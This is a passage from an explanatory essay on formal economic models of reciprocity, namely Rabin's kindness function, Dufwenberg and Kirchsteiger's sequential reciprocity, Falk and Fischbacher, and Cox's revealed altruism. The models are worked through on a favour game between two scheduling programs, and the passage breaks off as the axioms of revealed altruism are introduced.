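# Modelling reciprocity between AI agents in sequential and repeated interactions

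## What it means for one agent to reciprocate another

Reciprocity is the tendency to respond to kind treatment with kindness and to unkind treatment with unkindness. Economists have studied it mostly in people, but their formal models apply to any agent that makes choices, including software. For example, two programs, A and B, might schedule jobs for different companies on a shared computing cluster. On Monday, A gives B some of its spare time on the cluster, and on Tuesday B does the same for A. The log shows both favours but not B's reason for the second. That reason matters for predicting what B will do with a new partner, or on the last day before the companies' contract ends.

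B may have given time back so that A will keep giving. This is strategic reciprocity, in which an agent returns good for good and harm for harm because doing so raises its own payoff in later rounds. B may instead place a fixed value on A's results, and would then have given A the time whatever A had done on Monday. Examples of such fixed preferences are altruism, where A's gains count as good in themselves, and inequality aversion, where a gap between the two agents counts as bad. Or A's conduct on Monday may have changed how much B values A's results. B then has a reciprocal preference, meaning that the weight it puts on another agent's payoff depends on what that agent chose earlier, even when no future gain is at stake.

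Economists make much the same distinctions. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, a survey of the field, calls the strategic kind instrumental reciprocity and the kind that is part of an agent's preferences intrinsic reciprocity. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Fairness and Retaliation*, separate reciprocity from cooperation that people maintain for later gains and from altruism, which they describe as unconditional kindness. Economists disagree more about what motivates reciprocity, and Malmendier, te Velde and Weber (2014), in *Rethinking Reciprocity*, found them still struggling to agree on the right model of these motives.

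### The favour game

A payoff is the material amount an agent ends up with, such as money, machine hours or points. Utility assigns a number to each possible result, with higher numbers for results the agent prefers. A selfish agent's utility rises and falls with its own payoff. The utility of an agent that isn't selfish can also depend on someone else's payoff, so the theory needs both terms.

The favour game is a sequential game, meaning that one agent moves first and the other sees that move before choosing its own. A is the first mover and B the second mover, and each starts with 10 units. If A chooses Hold, the game ends. If A chooses Help, A loses c units and B gains 5. B then chooses either Keep, which leaves both totals unchanged, or Return, which takes 1 unit from B and gives A 2.

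| Course of play | A's payoff | B's payoff | (A, B) when c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 10 | (10, 10) |
| Help, then Keep | 10 − c | 15 | (8, 15) |
| Help, then Return | 12 − c | 14 | (10, 14) |

We can work out what selfish agents do by backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first. With c = 2, a selfish B that has received help keeps, because keeping gives it 15 rather than 14. A can work this out in advance, so a selfish A holds, which gives it 10, rather than helping, which would give it 8. These two plans form an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own plan.

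Holding is wasteful because it leaves 20 units in total, while Help followed by Return would leave 24, with B 4 units better off and A no worse off. A promise from B to return the favour wouldn't change the outcome, because B would still get 15 units by breaking it and only 14 by keeping it. The prediction depends on strong assumptions, which Smith and Wilson list for trust experiments: the agents reason backwards in this way, anonymous partners meet exactly once, and everyone knows all the payoffs.

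### Three reasons for returning the favour

A selfish B may well return favours if the agents can meet more than once. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game many times, and each tries to raise its total payoff across all rounds. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability p, and that A helps until B first keeps, then holds in every later round. Keeping gains B 1 unit in the current round but lowers its payoff in every later round from 14 to 10. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so B does at least as well by returning when 4p/(1 − p) ≥ 1, or p ≥ 1/5. With c = 2, A only breaks even, so c must be slightly lower for A to gain from taking part. If both agents know which round is last, B keeps in that round, so A holds in it, and by backward induction cooperation fails in every earlier round too. Tit-for-tat and similar rules rely on this kind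 of calculation about future rounds.

A fixed concern for A's payoff can lead B to return even in a single round. Let B's utility be its own payoff plus w times A's payoff. Returning lowers B's payoff by 1 unit and raises A's by 2, so B returns whenever w is at least 1/2. In this simple case, w is also B's willingness to pay, the amount of its own payoff that B would give up to raise A's by one unit. Inequality aversion can also lead B to return. In the two-agent version of the model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, an agent that is ahead loses a fraction β of a unit of utility for each unit of its lead. B is ahead by 7 if it chooses Keep and by 4 if it chooses Return. Its utility is therefore 15 − 7β from Keep and 14 − 4β from Return, so it returns when β is at least 1/3.

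With a reciprocal preference, the weight w depends on how A has treated B. For example, w might be 0.2 by default and rise to 0.6 once A has chosen to help. B would then return a favour that A chose to do, but keep a windfall of the same size. After bad treatment, w can also fall below zero, and B will then give up some of its own payoff to make A worse off. Battigalli (2025), in a set of lecture slides titled *Reciprocity*, describes the tendency as kindness towards those whom we perceive as kind. A formal model has to replace "perceive" with something computable. Some models use B's beliefs about what A intended, while others use only the options that A's choice left open to B.

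An agent can have several of these motives at once. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* treats helping now to get help later as complementary to taking pleasure in a friend's gain. But the motives respond to different changes in the situation, which can help an observer tell them apart. Sobel illustrates this with Paul, an executive who destroys company files after his boss, Marsha, fires him. If Paul is protecting his future returns, he should sabotage less as he gets older, and it may matter to him that people know who did it. If his utility depends only on who has how much, Marsha's wealth should matter. If he is reciprocating, he should do less damage when he thinks she had no choice. For software agents, the corresponding changes are the number of rounds left, the sizes of the payoffs, and whether the other agent could have acted differently. Sobel's warning about experiments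 applies here too. They can easily reject a particular model, but it is nearly impossible to reject a whole approach, because someone can usually build a new story of the same type after the fact.

Experiments suggest that people reciprocate from more than one of these motives. Fehr and Gächter ran a game in which four players chose how much to put into a common project and could then pay to cut the incomes of those who had put in little. In one version, the experimenters formed new groups every period so that nobody met the same person twice, which removed any later reward for punishing. Players punished low contributors almost as heavily there as in groups that stayed together for ten periods. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) instead used a repeated game without a fixed end, in which players could accept losses for a partner's benefit. Selfish,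 forward-looking play accounted for most of these sacrifices, though past kindness also had a subtler effect. People reciprocate even when they have nothing to gain from it, but in a continuing relationship much of what looks like gratitude may be planning for future gains.

### Why a utility over final payoffs is not enough

Two different histories of the favour game can leave B with the same options. In one, A chose Help. In the other, a fault in the cluster's software took 2 units from A and credited 5 to B, and A had no say in it. Either way, the payoffs are (8, 15) if B keeps and (10, 14) if B returns. A utility function defined only on final payoffs assigns one number to each pair, so B returns in both cases if (10, 14) has the higher number and keeps in both if it has the lower. No such function, whether it represents altruism, spite, inequality aversion or any blend of them, can make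 B return after A's help but keep after the fault.

The argument has a gap if the two numbers are exactly equal, because B could then break the tie one way after a chosen favour and the other way after a fault. Such tie-breaking is a poor explanation of actual behaviour. An altruistic B with w at exactly 1/2 is indifferent, but if Return lowers B's payoff by 0.9 instead of 1, B is no longer indifferent and acts the same way in both cases.

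Two standard experiments supply most of the evidence on this point. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but Fehr and Gächter report that responders very often reject offers below 30 percent of the sum. In the investment game, or trust game, a first mover sends any part of an endowment to a second mover. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second mover chooses how much to return. Selfish second movers would return nothing, so selfish first movers would send nothing. In fact, many first movers send money, many second movers return some, and second movers often return more when they receive more.

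These results alone don't establish reciprocal preferences, because inequality aversion can also lead a responder to reject a low offer. Experiments can separate the two explanations by keeping the second mover's options constant and varying how they came about. In one game, the proposer can offer only an 80–20 split (80 for the proposer) or a 20–80 split, while in another the proposer can also offer 50–50. In both games, a responder offered 20 can either accept, which gives the proposer 80, or reject, which leaves both with nothing. If responders care only about how much each player gets, the option of an equal split shouldn't affect their decision. Sobel cites experiments by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher in which responders were more likely to reject the 20 when the proposer could have offered half.

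Cox (2004) made a similar comparison for favours. One group of second movers played the ordinary investment game, while another received the same transfers knowing that the experimenters had imposed them. People returned more when the first mover had chosen the transfer, and the difference was largest after large transfers. *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* reports results from a smaller trust game that is close to the favour game. In that game, 21 of 33 second movers (64 percent) cooperated after the first mover had chosen to trust them, compared with 8 of 24 (33 percent) who made the same choice as dictators, with no earlier move by the other player. The samples are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a good part of the cooperation occurs without any earlier kindness, and without a control of this kind we would mistake it for reciprocity.

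Ordinary utility theory can treat the two histories differently if the outcome includes A's choice, as in "A gets 10, B gets 14, and A chose to help". Sobel grants that this is logically possible but considers it hardly useful, since the outcome would have to include a description of the whole game and of how the players expected each other to play it. A utility that takes account of A's choice in this way is also still a reciprocal preference, so anyone who defends ordinary utility theory like this concedes the main point.

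The economist David Levine's model is a more serious rival. In it, the weight that B puts on A's payoff depends on how altruistic A is, and B learns about A's character from A's generous acts. This could produce the pattern in Cox's experiment, since the second mover learns nothing about the first mover from a transfer that the experimenters impose. The two accounts should make different predictions when B already knows what A is like. That is rare among people but more plausible among programs, where B might have A's source code. B would then learn nothing new about A from being helped, and under Levine's model would have no reason to treat A any better for it.

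Utilities over payoffs can also fail to predict choices for reasons unrelated to reciprocity. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, describe an experiment by John List in which one player, the dictator, had $10 and a passive recipient had $5. When dictators could give up to $5, about 70 percent gave something. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20 percent took the dollar. The recipient took no action in either version, so reciprocity can't explain the shift. A sound test for reciprocity therefore has to change what the other agent did while keeping the responder's options the same.

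### Two test questions

In the favour game so far, A gives up c = 2 units to help B. If c is zero instead, the payoffs become (10, 10) for Hold, (10, 15) for Help and Keep, and (12, 14) for Help and Return. B still gains 5 units from the help, and B still gives up 1 unit to return the favour, which brings A 2. The only change is that A gives up nothing by helping. Does B still have the same reason to return the favour?

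The other question is whether B's regard for A should rise as much when A merely leaves a good arrangement in place as when A creates one. Suppose c is still 2, but a standing arrangement gives A 8 units and B 15 before anyone moves. A can cancel the arrangement, which would put both at 10. If A leaves it alone, B may keep or return on the same terms as before. Every payoff and every option matches the original game, but now A helps B by doing nothing. Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2009), in *Revealed Altruism*, call a choice that overturns the status quo an act of commission and one that upholds it an act of omission.

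## Kindness measured by beliefs about intentions

In the favour game, A's help is worth 5 units to B if B keeps everything, but only 4 if B returns the favour. So how much A meant to give depends on what A expected B to do next, which B has to guess. Several economists have built this guess into B's utility. Their models require first-order beliefs, about what another agent will do, and second-order beliefs, about what another agent believes.

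In ordinary game theory, an agent's utility depends only on what the players do. The economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1989) introduced psychological games, in which utility can also depend on the players' beliefs. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) works through one of their examples, the confidence game. Player 1 submits a proposal, and chance sends it to player 2 or player 3 with equal probability. Player 3 always prefers to reject it. Rejecting gives player 2 a utility of 1, while accepting gives it 6 times the probability of success that it thinks player 1 expects. Player 2 therefore wants to accept only if it thinks player 1 puts the chance of success above 1/6.

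In a psychological Nash equilibrium, each player does as well as it can given its beliefs, and all the beliefs are correct. The confidence game has three of these equilibria under the same rules, and they differ only in what the players expect. If everyone expects player 2 to accept, the proposal has a 1/2 chance of success, so accepting is worth 3 to player 2 and it accepts. If everyone expects player 2 to reject, accepting is worth nothing and it rejects. In the third equilibrium, player 2 accepts with probability 1/3, which makes the chance of success 1/6 and leaves player 2 indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

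### Rabin's kindness function

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, used psychological games to model kindness between two players who move at the same time. One of his examples shows why utility has to depend on beliefs. Two people choose separately between the opera and a boxing match. Both would rather go together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 the boxing. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to go to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him there too, he sees her choice as good for both of them and goes to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, he sees her as accepting a worse outcome herself to hurt him, and with enough resentment he'll go to the opera to spite her. Player 1 strictly prefers boxing in the first case and opera in the second, even though player 2's action is the same in both, so a utility function that depends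 only on actions can't represent his preferences.

To measure player i's kindness to player j, Rabin takes what i believes j will do and lists the payoff pairs that i could bring about. He defines the equitable payoff as the average of j's highest payoff on the list and j's lowest payoff among the Pareto-efficient pairs, where i can't make one player better off without making the other worse off. Kindness is the payoff i gives j minus the equitable payoff, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs i could have given j. If there is no gap, kindness is zero.

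In an example from a Columbia University lecture, player 1's four options pay the two players (3, 9), (4, 5), (7, 1) and (−1, −1). The last pair is worse for both players than any of the others, so Rabin's equitable payoff excludes it and, for player 2, is the average of 9 and 1, which is 5. An option's kindness is player 2's payoff minus 5, divided by the gap of 10 between player 2's highest and lowest payoffs, so the four options have kindness 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.6.

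In Rabin's model, a player's utility is its own material payoff plus the other player's believed kindness multiplied by one plus its own kindness. A player who feels well treated gains from being kind, and one who feels badly treated gains from being unkind. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 4X each, two defectors get X each, and a lone defector gets 6X while the other player gets nothing. If both expect cooperation, each sees the other's kindness as 1/2. Cooperating then gives 4X + 0.75 and defecting gives 6X + 0.25, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when X is below 1/4. When X is above 1/4, the extra money from defecting outweighs the gain from returning kindness, because kindness in this model never exceeds 1/2 however large the payoffs are. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for any positive X. If the rules force player 2 to cooperate, player 1 defects, because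 a forced choice shows no kindness.

### Why the model fails when one player moves first

Rabin thought that extending his model to sequential games was essential for applied work. In *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) use a sequential prisoner's dilemma to show the problem with applying his original model to such games. Player 2 sees player 1's choice before making her own. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. To apply Rabin's model, we have to treat the game as if both players chose complete plans at the start. If reciprocity matters enough to the players, it is then an equilibrium for player 1 to cooperate and for player 2 to plan to cooperate whatever player 1 does.

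Player 2's plan would have her reward player 1 for defecting, even though player 1's defection always leaves her worse off than cooperation would have. Rabin's conditions don't constrain this part of the plan, because player 1 cooperates and play never reaches it. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger note that people in experiments almost never rewarded defection.

Player 2's beliefs about player 1's intentions have to change when he moves. If she still believed after a defection that he was a cooperator, she would still see him as kind and might want to reward him. Requiring her to choose well at every point in the game, including points that play doesn't reach, would not prevent this.

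### Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger start from a finite game in which agents see all earlier moves. A strategy specifies an agent's choice at every point where it might have to move. Agent i judges its kindness to agent j by comparing the payoff it expects to give j with a reference payoff. Given what i believes j will do, the reference payoff is the average of the most j could get under any of i's strategies and the least j could get under any of i's efficient strategies.

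Agent i's strategy is inefficient if i has another strategy that never gives any player less, from any point the game could reach and whatever the other players do, and in at least one of these cases gives some player more. All other strategies are efficient. Whether a strategy is efficient doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

The filter stops absurd alternatives from making ordinary conduct look kind. Suppose A could also crash the computing cluster, leaving both agents with nothing. Without the filter, the least A could give B would fall from 10 to 0, and A would seem kind just for holding. The filter removes the option of crashing the cluster because it is worse for both agents than holding, whatever B does.

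The remaining definitions are short:

- i's kindness to j = the payoff i expects to give j − j's reference payoff
- i's utility = i's material payoff + Y × (i's kindness to j) × (how kind i believes j is to i)

Y is zero or positive and measures how sensitive i is to reciprocity. The product is positive when the two kindness terms have the same sign, so i gains by answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. i needs a second-order belief to judge how kind j is, because j's kindness depends on what j expected i to do. If Y is zero for everyone, the agents are selfish and ordinary backward induction applies.

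After each move, the agents update their beliefs. They become certain of the choices that led to the current point and treat those choices as deliberate, but keep their other beliefs. In a sequential reciprocity equilibrium, every choice maximises the agent's utility given its updated beliefs and its own plans for the rest of the game, and all the initial beliefs are correct. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prove that every game of this type has at least one such equilibrium, although it may involve random choices. They interpret the probabilities of these choices as the shares of a population that choose each option, rather than as one agent randomising. Backward induction won't generally find the equilibrium, because a move's kindness can depend on what would have happened in a part of the game that the agents never reached.

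### Solving the favour game

We can now solve the favour game with c = 2. Suppose A believes that B will return the favour with probability p. Help then gives B an average of 15 − p, while Hold gives B 10. Both are efficient, since A does better from Hold if B keeps and B always does better from Help. B's reference payoff is therefore (25 − p)/2, and the kindness of Help is

(15 − p) − (25 − p)/2 = (5 − p)/2.

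Once A has helped, B can leave A with 8 by keeping or 10 by returning. A's reference payoff is 9, so B's kindness is −1 if it keeps and 1 if it returns. B doesn't observe p and has to use its own belief about it. B's utilities are

- Return: 14 + Y(5 − p)/2
- Keep: 15 − Y(5 − p)/2

Returning is at least as good for B as keeping when Y(5 − p) ≥ 1. In equilibrium, B's belief about p has to match what B actually does. B can therefore return for certain only if the condition holds at p = 1, which means Y is at least 1/4. Keeping for certain is an equilibrium if Y is at most 1/5. Between these values, B is indifferent and returns with probability p = 5 − 1/Y. With Y = 2/9, for example, B returns half the time.

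B's willingness to return the favour falls as p rises. If A was counting on repayment, it meant to give B only 4 units rather than 5, so B sees the favour as less kind. The same effect appears in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's solution of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Player 2 always repays cooperation if Y is above 1, never if Y is below 1/2, and with probability (2Y − 1)/Y in between. This middle range is wider than in the favour game because expected repayment halves the first mover's kindness, from 1 to 1/2, whereas in the favour game it lowers it only from 2.5 to 2.

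The model also distinguishes the two histories, which no utility function over final payoffs can do. If a software fault moved the units, A had no choice, so the most and the least it could have given B are the same and its kindness is zero. B then keeps, however large Y is. This prediction is too strong for people, since a third of the second movers in the small trust game cooperated without any earlier move by the other player. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger deliberately leave out altruism and concern for equality, and they accept that their model can't explain why people give money away in dictator games. The model ignores which outcome was the status quo. At c = 0 the filter removes Hold, so Help has zero kindness.

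The value of Y also depends on the units. If we multiply every payoff in the favour game by 10, the threshold for certain return falls from 1/4 to 1/40, because the reciprocity term multiplies one payoff difference by another. An agent with a fixed Y would become more reciprocal as the stakes rose, which is the opposite of what Rabin's model predicts. To estimate Y across different games, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger suggest using the square root of the product and keeping the product's sign. This removes the dependence on units but makes the analysis much harder.

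A lot depends on the definition of efficiency. Rabin judges a choice's efficiency by what the player believes, so in the favour game it would depend on p. If A is certain that B will return, Help leads to (10, 14) and Hold to (10, 10). Hold is then inefficient, so Help has zero kindness and B keeps. If A has the slightest doubt, its expected payoff from Help falls below 10, so Hold is efficient again and the kindness of Help jumps to about 2. Under this definition, B has no equilibrium response to Help when Y is above 1/4, because B keeps if A is certain of repayment and returns if A has any doubt.

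In *Modelling Kindness*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) argue that such a jump is also psychologically implausible, because a tiny change in what A expects should have only a tiny effect on how kind A is. They revise their own definition in response to critics who had raised the "paradox of trust". The revised filter compares strategies only by the payoffs they give the agent that uses them. It gives the same reference payoffs at c = 2, so the solution above does not change.

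### Combining intentions with outcomes

*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) starts from a questionnaire about how people judge kindness, and its model lets outcomes matter in their own right. Kindness is the difference between the two agents' expected payoffs, multiplied by an intention factor. This factor is 1 when the other agent clearly had an alternative that would have treated the responder differently. When there was no reasonable alternative, the factor is lower, by an amount that can vary between responders.

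In the favour game with c = 2, B's expected payoff after Help is 15 − p and A's is 8 + 2p, so the outcome term is 7 − 3p. The intention factor is 1 because A could have held. If a software fault causes the transfer instead, the outcome term is the same but the intention factor is smaller. B may therefore still return part of the transfer, but it returns a chosen favour more readily. This fits the trust experiments better than a model in which an imposed transfer has no effect.

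The two models also differ in what they compare B's payoff with. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger use the other payoffs that A could have given B, while Falk and Fischbacher use A's own payoff. Suppose B had started with 2 units instead of 10. Help followed by Keep would leave A with 8 and B with 7. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, this help is exactly as kind as before. In Falk and Fischbacher's, the outcome term is now negative, so the help counts as unkind, but only slightly, because the intention factor is small when A had no way to give B more. This is an odd result, since A gave up 2 units to help B. For agents with very unequal resources, the choice between these reference points could matter more than the treatment of beliefs.

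### Experiments that vary the rejected alternative

The ultimatum experiments that Sobel cites also tested alternatives other than an equal split. In *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), proposers divided 10 points by choosing between two offers, one of which was always to keep 8 and give the responder 2. For each alternative, the table shows how often responders rejected the offer of 2 and how kind that offer is in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model if the proposer expects the responder to accept either offer.

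| The proposer's other option | Responders rejecting the offer of 2 | Kindness of offering 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Give 5, keep 5 | 44% | −1.5 |
| Give 8, keep 2 | 27% | −3 |
| Give 2, keep 8 (no real choice) | 18% | 0 |
| Give 0, keep 10 | 9% | 1 |

The rejection rate was about five times as high when the proposer could have split the points equally as when the only alternative was to give nothing. Final payoffs alone can't explain this difference.

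The figures don't fit a model based purely on intentions either. Eighteen percent of responders rejected the offer when the proposer had no alternative, so some people object to the outcome itself. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model also ranks the top two rows in the wrong order. In their model, the offer of 2 is most unkind when the proposer could have given 8, but responders minded more when the proposer had passed up an equal split. They seem not to have blamed proposers much for refusing to take the small share themselves. Falk and Fischbacher's intention factor allows for this, because it shrinks when the only better offer would have left the proposer far behind.

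The comparisons of rejection rates above don't measure what the players believed. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, asked players for their first- and second-order beliefs in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game, then checked each choice against Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model. About 80 percent of first movers made the choice that was best for their material payoff, best according to the model, or both. Nearly all the others were kinder than the model allows. This is a weak test for first movers, because purely selfish choices count as successes. The second movers' behaviour is stronger evidence for the model, because it was in line with the theory in both games.

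### What a software agent would need

Once we have solved the favour game by hand, B needs only one line of code, which compares Y(5 − p) with 1. In an unfamiliar game, B would need the material payoffs of both agents for every course of play, the options that A had turned down, a value for Y, an estimate of what A expected, and a way to find an equilibrium.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues automated this last step for some psychological games. They extended PRISM-games, a program that checks the behaviour of systems in which several agents interact under uncertainty. A user describes the players, their actions and utilities that can depend on how likely each action is. The program then looks for the psychological Nash equilibrium with the highest total utility. It checks every way of choosing which actions each player uses with positive probability. For each combination, a numerical solver looks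 for probabilities that make all of a player's used actions equally good and no unused action better. Two players with two actions each have 9 combinations to check, but with ten actions each they have more than a million. Kwiatkowska and colleagues accept that the method is efficient only for small games.

The program can also solve games with several stages by working backwards from the last. One example, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle meet repeatedly at a crossing, had 506 states over ten rounds and took about a minute to solve. But this method works only if utility at each stage depends on beliefs about actions at that same stage. Reciprocity violates this condition because a second mover's utility depends on what the first mover did earlier. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore treat their reciprocity example as a game of simultaneous moves, without updating beliefs.

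In that example, player 1 makes a fair or a greedy proposal, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. A fair proposal gives each player 5 whether or not player 2 accepts. A greedy proposal gives 9 to player 1 and 1 to player 2 if player 2 accepts, but 1 to player 1 and 9 to player 2 if player 2 rejects. When both players have a sensitivity of 1, the program finds an equilibrium in which player 1 is fair and player 2 accepts. Each player then has a total utility of 13, made up of 5 from material payoff and 8 from reciprocity.

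This equilibrium has the weakness that Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger found in Rabin's model. Player 2 plans to accept any proposal, but after a greedy one, the published formulas would give player 2 a utility of 17 from rejecting and −7 from accepting. The plan is part of an equilibrium only because player 1 never makes a greedy proposal. The 8 units of utility from reciprocity are also doubtful, because accepting a fair proposal does not benefit player 1 and so would not count as kind if beliefs were updated.

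The published kindness formula also has no efficiency filter. It averages the highest and lowest payoffs one player could give the other. In the same paper's ultimatum game, rejecting a greedy offer leaves both players with nothing, so Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's filter would exclude it from the reference payoff. Accepting would then have zero kindness instead of the 4.5 the program assigns. The program is an advance in computing equilibria where utility depends on beliefs, but it doesn't yet solve the sequential model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list games with belief updating as future work.

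### Many equilibria and hidden beliefs

Critics of belief-based models can object that they often allow several outcomes, and that the beliefs that decide between them are hidden. Suppose the favour game is changed so that c is 2.2, which means A loses 0.2 units overall even if B returns the favour, and B's Y is above 1/4. If everyone expects A to help, B's plan to return the favour is kind to A, and A helps as long as its own sensitivity is at least 0.05. If everyone expects A to hold, B's plan makes no difference to A, so A sees no kindness in it and holds. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria for the same two agents with the same payoffs.

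Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger find similar multiplicity in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. When both players have a Y above 1, player 1 may cooperate, defect or randomise. Only player 1's behaviour is ambiguous, since the model predicts a single response from player 2 for almost every value of Y. Rabin regards some multiplicity as realistic, because people sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and also defect when they expect others to defect.

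Sequential play can rule out equilibria in which neither player is kind. Rabin proved that every game in his model has such an equilibrium, and he wondered whether a first mover could force a second mover to feel goodwill. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger show that this is possible in the centipede game, where two players take turns either to end the game or to continue it. Continuing lowers the mover's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Selfish players stop at once. But in a game with M turns, where M is even, both players continue to the end in the only equilibrium if the player with the last turn has a sensitivity to reciprocity, Y, above 2/M. This threshold falls as the game gets longer, because the last player has received more favours by the time they decide.

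Experimenters can ask people about their hidden beliefs and pay them for accurate guesses. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger point out that a researcher with such data can test whether someone reciprocates without assuming that everyone has settled on an equilibrium, which would require their beliefs to be correct. In Dhaene and Bouckaert's experiment, people's beliefs were accurate on average in the prisoner's dilemma but biased in the ultimatum game.

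A developer could make software agents record their expectations before each move, which is easier than questioning people. But an agent that knows how its partner judges kindness has a reason to misreport its expectations. If B's Y is between 1/5 and 1/4, B returns the favour when it thinks A expected nothing back, and keeps when it thinks A was sure of repayment. So A gains by claiming that it expected nothing, even if it expected repayment.

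## Axioms for reciprocity based on the choices an agent leaves open

If B judges a favour by what A expected in return, B depends on information that only A has. The theory of revealed altruism, which Cox and colleagues published in 2008, leaves out A's expectations. B instead needs to know its opportunity set, which is the set of payoff pairs that A's choice left for B to choose from, and the opportunity sets that A's other options would have left. Two scheduling programs could work out all of these sets from the cluster's rules and log. The theory's name refers to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose out of a known set of options.

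The theory ranks preferences by how altruistic they are and opportunity sets by how generous they are, and two axioms connect the rankings. Roughly, generous treatment makes the second mover more altruistic, and the effect is stronger when the first mover changed the status quo to be generous.

### When one preference is more altruistic than another

Let m be the second mover's payoff and y the first mover's, so that in the pair (8, 15) from the favour game, y is 8 and m is 15. If the second mover's utility u(m, y) is smooth, its willingness to pay is

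WTP(m, y) = (∂u/∂y) / (∂u/∂m).

The numerator is the rate at which u rises with the first mover's payoff, and the denominator is the rate at which it rises with the second mover's own payoff. A WTP of 0.4 means that B would give up 0.4 units of its own payoff to raise A's by 1. A selfish agent has a WTP of zero, and a malevolent agent has a negative one. WTP passes smoothly through zero as slight goodwill turns into slight ill will. Economists more often use its inverse, the marginal rate of substitution, which is enormous for an agent that is almost selfish and jumps from a large positive number to a large negative one over the same change.

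When B's utility was its own payoff plus w times A's, WTP was w at every payoff pair. In general it varies with the payoffs. One family of preferences that Cox and colleagues use as an illustration has the utility function

u(m, y) = (m^α + θy^α)/α, with α below 1 and not zero,

which gives WTP = θ(m/y)^(1 − α). Here θ measures how much the agent cares about the other's payoff, and α controls how fast its willingness to give changes as it becomes richer or poorer than the other agent. For α = 0, the family uses u = m·y^θ instead, and WTP is θm/y. With θ = 0.4, B would then have a WTP of 0.4 when both agents have 10 units, and 0.75 at (8, 15), where B is well ahead.

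One preference is more altruistic than another if its WTP is at least as high at every payoff pair. Within this family, if two agents have the same α, the one with the higher θ is more altruistic. The definition also covers ill will, so an agent that would give up 0.1 units to reduce A's payoff by one unit is "more altruistic" than an agent that would give up 0.3.

Some pairs of preferences can't be ranked by how altruistic they are. In the Fehr–Schmidt model with β = 1/3, an agent has a WTP of 1/2 when it is ahead and a negative WTP when it is behind. Compared with this agent, one whose WTP is always 0.2 has a lower WTP when ahead and a higher WTP when behind, so neither agent's preferences are more altruistic than the other's.

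An observer has to infer WTP from choices. Cox and colleagues prove that, given suitable curvature in the preferences or the opportunity set, a more altruistic second mover facing the same set picks a point at least as favourable to the first mover, measured by the ratio of y to m. They also prove that nearly every point where the second mover doesn't throw away its own payoff is the best choice under some admissible preference. A single such choice therefore can't contradict the theory, so a test has to compare choices.

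### When one opportunity set is more generous than another

For any opportunity set G, let m\*(G) be the most that the second mover could get in it, and y\*(G) the most that the first mover could get. In the published theory, as Cox, Servátka and Vadovič (2012), in *Status Quo Effects in Fairness Games*, restate it, G is more generous than F if

- (a) m\*(G) − m\*(F) ≥ 0, and
- (b) m\*(G) − m\*(F) ≥ y\*(G) − y\*(F).

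Under condition (a), the second mover's best possible payoff doesn't fall. Under condition (b), it changes by at least as much as the first mover's, which excludes self-serving generosity, where the first mover gains more than the second.

The favour game with c = 2 gives B these two sets:

| A's choice | Payoff pairs left for B (A, B) | B's maximum | A's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
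| Help | (8, 15) or (10, 14) | 15 | 10 |

Helping raises B's maximum by 5 and leaves A's unchanged, so both conditions hold and Help is the more generous choice. The two maxima can come from different courses of play. Here, B gets 15 by keeping the units, while A gets 10 only if B returns the favour. The ranking doesn't depend on p, the probability A assigns to repayment, so A's help counts as equally generous whether or not A expected to be repaid.

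The ordering is partial, so it leaves some pairs of sets unranked. Suppose A had a third option, Pool, under which B could get at most 12 and A at most 14. Help is more generous than Pool, because B's maximum is 3 higher under Help and A's is 4 lower. But Pool and Hold are unranked. Pool raises B's maximum by 2 compared with Hold but raises A's by 4, so condition (b) fails. Hold isn't more generous than Pool either, because B's maximum is lower under Hold. Under these two conditions, a pair is unranked only when the set with the higher maximum for B raises A's maximum by even more. The theory then doesn't predict how B's regard for A differs between the two sets.

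Because the ordering uses only two numbers from each set, it can treat very different acts alike. Suppose that returning the favour reduced B's payoff by 12 units instead of 1, so that Help left B to choose between (8, 15) and (10, 3). Both maxima are the same as before, so this set is exactly as generous as the original, although B would now lose most of its payoff by repaying A. Waste can also count as generosity. If A destroys 3 of its own units and B still has 10, B's maximum is unchanged and A's has fallen, so both conditions hold and the waste is more generous than holding. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, the waste would not count as kind, because B gets the same either way.

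### Axioms R and S

Let C be the collection of opportunity sets that the first mover can choose from, and let P(G) be the second mover's preferences after the first mover has chosen G. Axiom R, for reciprocity, is:

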